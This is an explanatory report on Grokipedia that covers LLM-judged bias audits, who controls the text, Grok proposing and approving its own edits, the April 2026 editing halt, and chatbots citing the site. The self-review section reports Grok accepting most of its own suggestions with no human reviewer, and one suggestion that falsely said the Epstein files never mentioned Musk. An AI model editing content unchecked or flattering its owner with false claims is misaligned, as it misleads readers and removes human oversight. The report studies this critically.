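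### Praise and conflict in opening sections

Hadad and colleagues studied only the opening sections of articles, which are often all that people read. They selected 395 widely viewed pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and kept the 374 whose openings were long enough. A language model marked the sentences that praised their subject and those that emphasized conflict or controversy. Each page received a score for each kind of framing, equal to the share of sentences in its opening section that used it.

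The correlation between Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's praise scores was 0.47 for US politics and 0.65 for geopolitics. For their conflict scores, it was 0.41 and 0.65, respectively. Hadad and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial similarity. However, a uniform shift in scores doesn't affect a correlation. If Grokipedia's openings scored 20 percentage points higher on praise than Wikipedia's on every page, the correlation would still be 1.

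The seven named exceptions are all figures of the American right. Grokipedia's openings had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's for Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, and more praise for Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones. But these are the pages that stood out on a chart, and changing one sentence in a five-sentence opening can move its score by 20 points. Average scores for each party would be better evidence than a list of names.

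Praise can also be deserved. An opening section on Nelson Mandela with no praise would be strange, so a high score shows slant only when compared with how the same work treats similar people.

### A stretched political spectrum

Koch and Posztos compared Republicans with Democrats. They defined an article's lean as the average probability, across its sentences, that the writer supports conservatives, minus the same average for liberals. In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For 590 Democrats the figure was 53%, and the average difference in lean between the two sites was almost exactly zero.

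That zero conceals a change. In Democrats' biographies the conservative probability rose by 0.044 and the liberal one by 0.043, so the two canceled out. To find out what was happening, Koch and Posztos matched 1,022 politicians to DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress, with liberals below zero and conservatives above it. For the November articles, the best-fitting line was

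change in lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The biography of a Democrat at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left, and that of a Republican at 0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favoring a party. Consistent with this, lean rises about twice as steeply with voting record on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. But there is also a general shift of 0.067 to the right, so a biography moves left only if the politician is more liberal than about −0.3.

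The classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge. A fuller account of a conservative senator's votes would probably sound more conservative even if the writer were neutral. Koch and Posztos found a similar slope in the third of pairs closest in length, which makes extra detail a less likely explanation. They also ran a phrase count like Greenstein and Zhu's. Phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, with no such increase in biographies of Democrats. This supports the finding that conservatives' biographies move right but doesn't test whether liberals' biographies move left.

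### The Ghent audit of 1,394 politicians

Vlahos and colleagues at Ghent University asked language models directly whether articles were neutral. To measure each politician's views without a language model, they used V-Party, a dataset in which political scientists rate parties around the world. They gave each of the 1,394 members of government their party's scores on nine dimensions, including economic left-right position, support for LGBT equality, openness to immigration, and commitment to democratic pluralism.

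Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favor), with 0 for neutral. The models' instructions included a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's rule.

On average, the four judges rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7% of the time. The judges often disagreed, so these averages don't correspond to a specific set of biased articles.

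To find out which politicians each encyclopedia treated better, Vlahos and colleagues fitted a regression for each:

rating = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉ + judge + error

The nine *x* terms are the party's scores, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Each β is the change in rating that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in that score while the other eight stay the same. The judge term allows for some judges being more generous than others, and α is the starting point for a politician whose party is average on everything. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect:

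| Position of the politician's party | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Wikipedia minus Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | −0.005 | 0.221* | −0.226* |
| Supports LGBT equality | 0.077* | −0.095* | 0.172* |
| Committed to pluralism | 0.038 | 0.119* | −0.081* |
| Supports women's equality at work | 0.005 | −0.050* | 0.055* |
| Avoids populism | −0.025 | −0.066* | 0.041 |
| Culturally inclusive | −0.024 | −0.047* | 0.023 |
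| Open to immigration | 0.036* | 0.026 | 0.010 |

(The other two dimensions, secularism and avoiding the exchange of favors for votes, had no significant effect.)

Grokipedia favored politicians from economically right-wing parties and portrayed those from socially liberal parties more negatively. Wikipedia slightly favored social liberals and showed no economic tilt. Describing the two works only as "left" or "right" therefore obscures that they slant on different questions.

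For a politician from an average party, Grokipedia's article was rated 0.165 points more favorable than Wikipedia's on a five-point scale. This gap grew by 0.226 points for each standard deviation the party was further right on economics, and shrank by 0.172 for each standard deviation it was more supportive of LGBT equality. For an otherwise average party one standard deviation to the right on economics, Grokipedia's article would therefore be 0.39 points more favorable. For a party one standard deviation to the left on economics and one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality, Wikipedia's would be more favorable by 0.23 points. Party positions explained only about 12% of the variation in the gap, so they poorly predict the gap for any one biography.

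A favorable rating can also reflect a good record. The pluralism score measures a party's commitment to democratic norms and free elections, and a fair article on a minister who helped rig an election would be unflattering. The last column largely avoids this difficulty because both encyclopedias are describing the same person, but it doesn't show which one describes that person fairly.

### How far the judges agree

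Claude rated 25% of the biographies as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the same biographies as neutral, so an audit using only one of these models would have reported very different levels of bias depending on which it chose.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 4.4 |
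| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.1% | 5.5 |

All four judges found Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, but the size of the difference depends on which judges are included. Without Claude, the shares rated biased fall from 39% to about 24% for Grokipedia and from 29.7% to about 18% for Wikipedia.

The audit's conclusion that both encyclopedias generally favor politicians also depends on Claude's ratings. The regression figures imply that, on average, Mistral (−0.07), DeepSeek (−0.05) and Grok (−0.04) rated Wikipedia's portrayal of politicians as slightly unfavorable, and only Claude (0.27) rated it as clearly favorable. Every judge's average for Grokipedia was favorable, though DeepSeek's only barely. The ratings therefore support the conclusion for Grokipedia but leave it uncertain for Wikipedia.

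Vlahos and colleagues gave the most attention to Grok's ratings of Grokipedia. Grok rated 976 Wikipedia articles and 914 Grokipedia articles as neutral. The gap is 4.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% margin of 3.5, so it is probably real but could be small. This result weakens the objection that only models from rival companies rate Grokipedia poorly. However, the instructions didn't name the encyclopedia, so Grok may not have recognized the text as coming from a Grok model.

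Agreement among the judges is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected people, since models with similar training may all rate Wikipedia's style as neutral because it is familiar. Vlahos and colleagues tried to assemble a varied panel because research they cite shows that most leading models lean left of center. They had no human ratings to check the panel against.

They tested whether a definition of neutrality modeled on Wikipedia's rule had given Wikipedia an advantage by removing it from the instructions and repeating the ratings for 100 article pairs. Removing it made little difference. The judges gave the same rating 86.25% of the time, and 93.8% of ratings stayed on the same side (favorable, unfavorable or neutral). But the shorter instructions still described a neutral article as having "balanced treatment of controversies" and a neutral tone, so the test doesn't show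 what the judges would conclude under a different idea of neutrality, such as giving each side equal space.

### The case that Wikipedia leans left

Most of these studies measure how far Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's critics have evidence that it isn't a neutral baseline. In the Manhattan Institute report *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) selected 1,628 names and terms with political associations, mostly from existing lists to avoid cherry-picking. He extracted English Wikipedia paragraphs that mention them and had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo rate how each paragraph used the term, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

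He found a mild to moderate tendency to mention right-leaning names more negatively. This applied to American politicians, Supreme Court justices, journalists, news organizations and Western prime ministers. He found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

Bayer (2024), in a Signpost review also called *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, took the report seriously but pointed out that Rozado had not compared the model's ratings with those of human readers. Some of the ratings are odd. For example, the model rated the mention of the Yankee Institute, a Connecticut think tank, as positive in a paragraph that says a woman is its president and lists her other work. Random mistakes like this would mostly obscure a difference between left and right rather than create one. A left-leaning model would be a more serious problem, and only human ratings could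 rule that out.

Bayer's second objection is that eight of the ten groups of people and organizations were American, while Wikipedia's editors and readers are spread around the world. He also mentions a disputed theory that Republicans in Congress have moved further from the center than Democrats have. If more extreme politicians attract more criticism everywhere, an encyclopedia that reported the criticism accurately would show the same pattern Rozado found.

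Bayer's main question is what an unbiased encyclopedia would look like. Rozado assumes it would use left-leaning and right-leaning names with equally positive sentiment. Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics is 97% male because the winners are, but by similar reasoning a fair list would have as many women as men. Individual records matter in politics too. Of two Australian conservatives, Tony Abbott had the most negative average sentiment among Western leaders, and Scott Morrison roughly tied for the most positive.

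These objections show that the difference could have an innocent explanation. They don't show that it has one.

The critics have a stronger argument about sources. AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news media, compared its ratings with those of Wikipedia's editors. The editors classed 22 of 29 right-leaning outlets as generally unreliable or worse and reached no consensus on five more, so they considered at most two reliable. They rated 84% of left-leaning outlets as generally reliable.

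Either the right-leaning outlets publish more false stories, or the editors judge them more strictly. AllSides' count can't show which. An auditor could find out by checking whether right-leaning outlets get worse ratings than other outlets with similar records of errors and corrections. In either case, a Wikipedia editor who applies the neutrality rule correctly will give little space to an argument that appears mainly in right-leaning outlets.

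AllSides also lists seven studies that find a left-wing bias at Wikipedia. At least two are by Rozado and two are by researchers at Harvard, so the seven are not all independent. Bayer, however, mentions a study that found Wikipedia's coverage somewhat biased against center-left members of parliament in Germany and France. For English Wikipedia, though, phrase counts, sentiment ratings and the Ghent judges' assessments all showed some tilt towards Democrats or social liberals. Because these methods have different weaknesses, a mild left lean in its political articles is likely, at least by American standards.

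### Why there is no neutral zero

Researchers who measure slant have to choose what counts as neutral. Greenstein and Zhu put the neutral point between the two parties in the US Congress, and Rozado defines it as equal sentiment towards both sides. Public health insurance for everyone is a left-wing proposal in Congress, but British Conservatives have supported a national health service for decades. An article that took such a service for granted could therefore seem slanted to an American reader but not to a British one. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales argued in 2006 that the site's neutrality can't depend on matching the population of the United States, because its community is international.

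Another disadvantage of using Wikipedia as the zero point is that any correction of its slant counts as slant. If Wikipedia's article on a tax scored −2 on an agreed left-right scale and a rival's balanced article scored 0, the auditor would report a shift of 2 points to the right.

The midpoint between two encyclopedias is an unreliable standard of balance because it depends on both of their positions, so a publisher could make its earlier slant look moderate by becoming more extreme. On a scale where 0 is balanced, if Wikipedia were at −1 and Grokipedia at 5, the midpoint would be 2, which is further from balance than Wikipedia. If Grokipedia then moved to 11, the midpoint would move to 5, and Grokipedia's old position would look neutral.

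Taking the midpoint between two works makes even less sense for matters of fact. If one work gives the age of the Earth as 4.5 billion years and another as 6,000, the midpoint, about 2.25 billion, is wrong.

Greenstein and Zhu compared matched articles and reported only which work leaned further, so they didn't have to identify the truth on each subject. Koch and Posztos likewise interpret only differences between Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Their results can support the claim that Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans sound more conservative than Wikipedia's. An auditor who wanted to call either version neutral would first have to state a standard of fairness and defend it to people with different political views.

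## Who controls the text and whether readers can see it change

An auditor who finds that an encyclopedia favors one side will want to know who could have caused the bias and who could correct it. That depends on who has editorial control, meaning the power to set the writers' instructions, choose the sources, accept or refuse changes, and hide the record of changes. An encyclopedia whose owner holds all four powers can still be accurate and fair, but readers have to trust the owner to keep it that way.

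### Four powers at three encyclopedias

| Power | Britannica | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the instructions | The editors | Volunteers, through public discussion | xAI |
| Choose the sources | Authors and editors | Whoever writes the passage, within rules that volunteers set | Grok, under xAI's instructions |
| Accept changes | The editors | Other volunteers, usually after the change appears | Grok |
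| Hide the record | The company | Administrators and a few more senior volunteers | xAI |

Britannica controls its text as centrally as Grokipedia does, but its website lists recent revisions with a short description of each. It doesn't show the earlier wording, so a reader can learn that a paragraph changed but not how.

Wikipedia spreads control of its text among many people, but very unevenly. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt estimated that, in its first ten years, about 1% of editors contributed 77% of the content. English Wikipedia has several hundred administrators, chosen by other volunteers, who can block editors, delete articles and protect pages. The mildest common form of protection shuts out accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. On some heavily disputed subjects, including the Arab-Israeli conflict, an editor needs 500 edits and an account at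 least 30 days old.

Wikipedia administrators can hide old revisions, for example ones that libel someone, and a smaller group can hide text even from administrators. Deleting an article removes its whole history from public view. Most ordinary disagreements stay on the record, though. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* puts Wikipedia edits at around a quarter of a million a day, and readers can see the wording before and after nearly all of them.

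Outsiders can't read Grokipedia's instructions, but some articles may have accidentally revealed one. Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media noticed that some contained the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki". The words look like part of the model's working notes, and suggest that xAI had told Grok not to cite Wikipedia. That would explain why Grokipedia cites Wikipedia so rarely even though so much of its text came from it.

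McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, argues that Grokipedia is less a successor to Wikipedia than a return to an older, top-down approach. That alone is a weak objection, because Britannica has always worked this way. McGrady later describes the system more specifically as "vertically integrated". Musk's companies own the encyclopedia, the AI model that writes it, and the social network X, which seems to supply much of the model's news.

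People may find it easier to change their own biographies on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Adair left his Wikipedia article alone because, as he understands its conflict-of-interest policy, people may not edit their own biographies. On Grokipedia, anyone with an account can propose changes to their own entry, whether to correct a wrong birthplace or to remove a scandal.

### Grok's suggestions to itself

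The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected Grokipedia's suggested edits from October 2025 to January 2026, using a public feed on the site. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) reports that suggestions from Grok rose sharply in December, overtook those from people, and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

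If Grok made 75 of every 100 suggestions, it would have accepted about 50 of its own and 17 or 18 from people. Nearly three-quarters of the accepted changes would then have had no human proposer or reviewer.

Some of Grok's refusals look like good editing. After Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok proposed adding this to her article. It then rejected its own proposal on the ground that passing attention on social media would "dilute focus on notable events". Grok rejected a third of the suggestions, but that doesn't show that the other two-thirds were sound. Because the same model proposes and reviews edits, a mistake that leads to a suggestion could easily go undetected in the review.

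On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him. A new batch released the day before mentioned Musk several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, so the false claim may never have appeared in the article.

DiResta and Robertson also report, using the Tow Center's data, that the median time to a decision on a suggestion was about three minutes. A model can read several web pages in that time, so a quick decision isn't necessarily careless. But neither a model nor a person can consult a print-only book that quickly.

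### The halt of April 2026

DiResta and Robertson began their audit after one of them noticed suggested edits that had been pending for more than six weeks. They at first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested a routine update. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, didn't mention that the company had first sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested the same update. The article still described the sale as upcoming on 6 August, according to Gil (2026) in *Is Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Dead?*.

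The researchers then looked at popular articles, where they expected any remaining activity to show up. Grokipedia has no public ranking of articles by popularity, but its search box suggests the most viewed articles whose titles contain a given word. The researchers entered the 10,000 most common title words from a site map of 5.9 million pages and collected over 300,000 articles. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggested edits in total.

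The sample covers about 5% of the site and favors articles that Grokipedia counts as popular. Those counts are doubtful, because the site's data show over 83 million views of Barack Obama's article since launch, while the analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits to the entire site in June 2026. Automated requests may account for many of the views. The sample would be bad for estimating the accuracy of a typical article, but it is suitable for finding any sign that editing had continued.

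Grok accepted or rejected almost no suggestions after 25 April. On the ChatGPT article, it approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day readers made them, and every later one was still pending. Decisions had stopped on the largest political articles and also on one about a second-division football club, so avoidance of sensitive subjects is an unlikely explanation.

In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. They can't all have arrived after the halt if the published figures cover the same articles. People submitted an average of 216 a week after April, which over about 15 weeks comes to

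216 × 15 ≈ 3,200

The other 9,800 or so must have been waiting already, so Grok's quick median decision time from the winter probably didn't last until reviewing stopped. Grok's two automated accounts, which had made 57.8% of all the suggestions, stopped in stages between March and mid-April, which also suggests a gradual shutdown.

DiResta and Robertson rule out a flood of spam as the cause, because 97% of suggestions were tagged as factual updates and Grok had approved 76.5% of these before the halt. The tag is weak evidence because it describes the type of change, not its accuracy. The approval rate is better evidence that Grok could still handle the suggestions it received.

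xAI could have kept rewriting articles after the queue stopped, so the researchers compared copies in the Wayback Machine, an independent archive of web pages. About 480 articles had copies from both before and after 24 April, and none showed a change in its main text. If those articles were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share that had changed would be about 3/480, or 0.6%. That limit would still allow about 37,000 changed articles among six million. But the archive mostly saves pages that people care about, which an active publisher would be most likely to update.

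The halt hurt a small group of contributors most. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and the busiest had submitted over 8,000 across 4,000 articles. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he believed was an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. Wikipedia's volunteers can usually keep working when an administrator disappears, but Grokipedia's contributors could only keep adding suggestions to the queue. People with false statements in their biographies had nobody to appeal to.

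### Accepted edits that became rejected

The audit also found that past entries in Grokipedia's edit log had changed. Each suggested edit refers to a passage that a reader highlighted. On 14 March, Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia, and many of the highlighted passages no longer existed in the same form. The site then relabeled accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found."

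The Tow Center's saved copy lists ten suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, all approved. On the live site, nine of the ten later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. An auditor who relied on the live log would have found an acceptance rate of 10% instead of 100%.

This was probably a software fault, since anyone trying to conceal the edits would have had little reason to leave their contents in place. A fault damages an audit as much as concealment would. If DiResta and Robertson calculated the 76.5% approval rate from the later log, the relabeled suggestions would have lowered it, and Grok originally approved a larger share.

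Nobody could have discovered the relabeling from the live site alone. The public feed that the Tow Center used was working on 12 January but was returning an error by 5 March, so another group couldn't have repeated the collection the same way. A public log helps readers only if whoever runs it doesn't change old entries, and outsiders can confirm that only if they save copies.

### The restart

Editing resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish technology report dated 30 September, says Grok is rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again. Adair says the new home page always seems to feature the article on Musk.

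Little else has come out since. In November, Adair still found the articles often out of date. He noted that Grokipedia shows readers' suggestions and whether Grok approved them, but that this is less complete than Wikipedia's record of every change and who made it. Nobody seems to have repeated the August audit, so it isn't clear whether Grok ever decided on the 13,002 waiting suggestions or whether xAI corrected the false rejections. xAI doesn't seem to have explained the halt either, and outsiders couldn't have told whether it was a bug, an attempt to save money or a planned rebuild.

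### Whether the owner's views shape the articles

Musk's companies control Grokipedia, but that doesn't prove he shapes particular articles. Critics who think he does usually start with the article on Musk himself. In *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia*, Harrison points to the article's quotation from a former SpaceX employee, who called Musk "the best mentor I ever had". At launch, NBC News noticed that the article, unlike Wikipedia's, left out the gesture Musk made in January 2025, which many people saw as a Nazi salute. Futurism complained that the article on Tesla's Cybertruck promoted the vehicle and criticized its press coverage. Other reviewers found that articles on gender transition and Neuralink, his brain-implant company, matched his public opinions.

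In a 2022 article, Harrison wrote that Musk, once a fan of Wikipedia, became angry that the first sentence of his entry called him an investor. CJR cites a *New York Times* analysis that found he has had Grok's answers changed case by case. He could plausibly interfere with Grokipedia too, though xAI may handle the chatbot and the encyclopedia separately.

Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* argues that Grok rewrote a minority of articles, often on sensitive topics, "to highlight a specific narrative". The pattern of rewriting is well documented, but the purpose is inferred.

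Other possible explanations include the web pages that Grok retrieves. Harrison suspects that Grokipedia prefers first-person sources to independent reporting. If so, any chief executive with a good publicity department would get a flattering article. Sanger traced several mistakes in his own entry to bad sources, with no sign that anybody had ordered the mistakes. The training data could also matter if they include many posts by Musk's admirers. So could readers' suggestions, since people who like Musk are probably more willing than others to volunteer for his encyclopedia.

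A general instruction is harder to classify. If xAI told Grok to distrust established newspapers, that would remove much of the criticism of Musk without mentioning him, because newspapers published most of it. Musk would have influenced his own article, perhaps without meaning to.

Reporters' choice of examples is also a problem. Many chose the article on Musk because they expected it to flatter him, but hardly anyone has checked whether Grokipedia describes other executives, such as the head of Toyota, as favorably.

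### A test with matched articles

Articles on subjects unconnected with Musk could help distinguish between these explanations. If Grok relies too much on company publicity, its articles on other manufacturers should be flattering too. If xAI protects its owner in particular, those articles should be less flattering than the ones on Musk's companies, or not flattering at all.

An auditor could list articles on Musk, his companies and their products, and match each with one on a similar subject in which he has no interest. A Tesla model might go with a Hyundai, and a SpaceX rocket with a European one. OpenAI would be a bad match for xAI, because the two compete and Musk has fought it in court. If Grokipedia treated a rival harshly, the gap would mix favor towards Musk with hostility towards his opponents. Readers who don't know which encyclopedia an article comes from would then rate it from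 −2 (very unfavorable) to 2 (very favorable). The calculation is

owner effect = (G − W for owner-related articles) − (G − W for matched articles)

where G and W are the average ratings for Grokipedia and Wikipedia. With invented ratings:

| Articles | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | G − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-related | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Matched | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The owner effect is 1.1 − 0.5, or 0.6. The other 0.5 also appears on subjects in which the owner has no interest, so an auditor who looked only at the first row would have wrongly blamed him for the whole 1.1.

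The test needs a fair number of articles. If there are 40 matched sets and the effect varies among them with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin is 2 × 1.5 / √40, or about 0.47. With an average effect of 0.6, the true effect is then probably between 0.13 and 1.07. With only ten sets, the margin would be 0.95, and the same average could easily be due to chance.

If Grok had rewritten most of the owner-related articles but copied most of the matched ones, the ordinary effects of rewriting would look like favoritism. The auditor should therefore compare rewritten owner-related articles with matched articles that were also rewritten.

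Musk's defenders could fairly object that the effect might come from Wikipedia. He has attacked the site for years, and if its editors have become hostile to him, their articles would lower W in the first row and raise the result. Rating Britannica's articles on the main subjects would help settle this. For subjects on which Musk is merely outspoken, such as gender transition, the matched subjects would have to be equally divisive ones that he rarely mentions.

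Even clear evidence that an encyclopedia favors its owner wouldn't show why. If the extra praise mostly cited Tesla's press releases, retrieval would be the likelier cause. If archived copies showed an article changing soon after Musk complained about it, with no new source, that would point to an instruction. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Ruwiki, where the edits left a trail

Ruwiki, a Russian encyclopedia launched in 2023, began as a copy, or fork, of Russian Wikipedia. Its editors changed articles to conform to Russian law. In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with the originals.

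Ruwiki runs on MediaWiki, the same software as Wikipedia, which keeps a history of each page. If a sentence differs between the two sites, a researcher can see whether Ruwiki's editors or Wikipedia's volunteers changed it after Ruwiki copied the article. Trokhymovych and colleagues used these histories to identify the articles that Ruwiki changed. They examined when Ruwiki's editors made the changes, which places and subjects the articles covered, and what text the editors added or removed. They then sorted the changes by topic and estimated how many articles each topic affected.

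Most of the articles were unaltered copies. The politically important changes were in a small minority of articles, with the war in Ukraine a prominent subject. An average similarity score for the whole site would have been close to 1, which would have hidden these changes.

Some of the researchers worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which has an interest in how a rival fork looks, but others can check their examples in the page histories. The researchers could also compare the edits with Russia's published laws. An auditor of Grokipedia has neither a full history nor the instructions. Ruwiki's page histories still leave some questions about control open, because they identify the account that made an edit but not whoever ordered it.

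The exiled Russian news outlet Meduza compared Grokipedia with Ruwiki in October 2025. It found Grokipedia's coverage of the war less openly propagandistic than Ruwiki's, but more favorable to Russian talking points than Wikipedia's. Ruwiki was therefore the more slanted of the two on this subject, even though its changes were easier to trace, which makes slant easier to prove.

### An encyclopedia with people in charge of the model

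DiResta and Robertson don't object to AI-written encyclopedias in principle. They found many of Grokipedia's articles thorough and well structured, and think that a model working with humans could cover important people and events more broadly and deeply. Adair advises Wikipedia's editors to learn from Grok's success with obscure sources, which suggests one way for models and editors to work together. A model could find a source and draft the change, and an editor could decide whether to use it, with the page history recording both steps. Wikipedia's ban on generated article text would rule out the drafting, but not using a model to find sources that an editor then reads.

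People could feasibly review all the suggestions, but not all the articles. The August audit included 225,496 suggestions, which is fewer than the number of edits Wikipedia's volunteers make in a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 38,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working for a year. Reading six million articles for half an hour each would take three million hours, or more than 1,600 people working for a year. A publisher would have to choose which articles people check first, and biographies of living people are an obvious place to start because mistakes there can do the most harm.

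Human approval is also useful only if reviewers check the suggestions carefully. A volunteer with hundreds of plausible suggestions to review may start accepting nearly all of them, and the log would still show that a person had checked each one. The publisher could test for this by adding a few suggestions it knows are false and counting how many the volunteers reject.

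## What happens when other AI systems cite or learn from these works

Far fewer people visit Grokipedia than Wikipedia, but people can come across Grokipedia's claims without opening the site. A chatbot may look up a Grokipedia article while answering a question, or its developer may have trained it on the text. An error spreads differently by each route and needs a different correction.

### Retrieval and training

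Suppose a Grokipedia article gives the wrong year of death for an obscure botanist. When someone asks a chatbot about her, its software searches the web and gives the model passages from a few of the top results. The wrong year reaches the user only if the article ranks high enough, the software picks the passage with the date, and the model repeats it. The answer usually links to its sources, so the user can trace the year back to the article. Once Grokipedia corrects the article and the search engine indexes the new version, the chatbot can give the right year. The chatbot's developer could also exclude Grokipedia from its searches.

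Training takes longer and leaves less evidence. A single page usually has little influence because a training set contains so many. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that one large model's accuracy on trivia questions rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant training documents went from about 10 to 10,000. A model probably wouldn't learn the botanist's wrong year unless other sites copied it. But if a model did learn it, the answer would have no link to the source, and correcting the article wouldn't change the model.

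Triedman and Mantzarlis released nearly all of Grokipedia's launch version as a public dataset. Auditors need such copies, but xAI can no longer withdraw those articles from circulation. A future model could therefore learn an error from an old copy, even if Grokipedia has since corrected it.

There is much more evidence about retrieval than about training, because anyone can see when a chatbot cites Grokipedia. Developers rarely list the websites they train on, and none seems to have said whether it trains on Grokipedia.

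### What reporters found in January 2026

When the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then a new OpenAI model, more than a dozen questions, the model cited Grokipedia nine times (Çelebi, 2026). According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the subjects included the Iranian government's ties to MTN-Irancell, a telecommunications company, and the British historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in the libel suit brought by the Holocaust denier David Irving. Evans had complained in November 2025 about several false statements in his Grokipedia entry. The Guardian reported that ChatGPT, citing Grokipedia, repeated claims about him that the newspaper had already debunked. This seems to be the clearest published case of an error passing from Grokipedia to a chatbot's users.

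GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia when the reporters asked about media bias against Donald Trump, but thousands of other pages discuss that subject. The result is less reassuring for obscure subjects, such as the ownership of an Iranian phone company, where Grokipedia competes with few other pages in English and invented claims are hardest to catch.

OpenAI replied that its model searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and uses safety filters to avoid links associated with severe harms. Filters of this kind would not normally catch factual errors such as a wrong date.

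Other chatbots also drew on Grokipedia. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that its content was appearing in answers from Anthropic's Claude. A Verge report, excerpted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, added Perplexity, Microsoft's chatbot and three Google products: Gemini, AI Mode (a chatbot version of Google's search) and AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results). Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that AI Overviews usually listed Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often put it among the first.

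### How many citations

The Guardian's reporters chose their own questions, so nine citations can't show how common the practice was. The larger counts come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. It gave The Verge figures for ChatGPT in January, and Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (2026) published a count across several AI systems on 3 March:

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia's lead |
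|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responses citing it, out of 13.6 million prompts (January) | 263,000 | 2.9 million | 11 times |
| Citations across AI systems (March) | 356,200 | 24.9 million | 70 times |
| Estimated monthly page views from search (March) | 1.3 million | 2.1 billion | 1,615 times |

Grokipedia appeared in about 2% of the ChatGPT responses and Wikipedia in about 21%. Wikipedia's lead was much bigger in the March count, partly because most Wikipedia citations came from AI Mode and AI Overviews, while Grokipedia's came mainly from ChatGPT and AI Mode. ChatGPT had also begun citing Grokipedia less by then.

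Ahrefs concluded that AI systems cite Grokipedia relatively often for a site with so little search traffic. The article advertises the two Ahrefs products that supplied the data, one of which measures how often AI systems mention a brand. Ahrefs therefore benefits if companies worry about AI citations, though it has no obvious reason to favor either encyclopedia. The prompts Ahrefs used are also not a random sample of what people ask chatbots.

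Ahrefs's figures for citations per page are less dependable than its totals. It reports 0.48 for Grokipedia and 6.69 for Wikipedia, a 14-fold difference. But it had found only 3.7 million Wikipedia pages and 737,930 Grokipedia pages, when Grokipedia claimed over five million. Dividing the citations by the sites' own totals, roughly six million articles for Grokipedia and seven million for Wikipedia, gives about 0.06 and 3.6 per page, a 60-fold difference.

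A citation is not an error, and most of these answers may have been correct. For a rough idea of the scale, suppose that each of the 263,000 ChatGPT responses took one claim from Grokipedia, and that 1.8% of those claims were false, as in Saeed and Razniewski's test against Wikipedia:

263,000 × 0.018 ≈ 4,700

That is about one response in 2,900. The true rate could easily be higher, because Saeed and Razniewski tested heavily edited subjects and chatbots seem to use Grokipedia for obscure ones.

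### After the January peak

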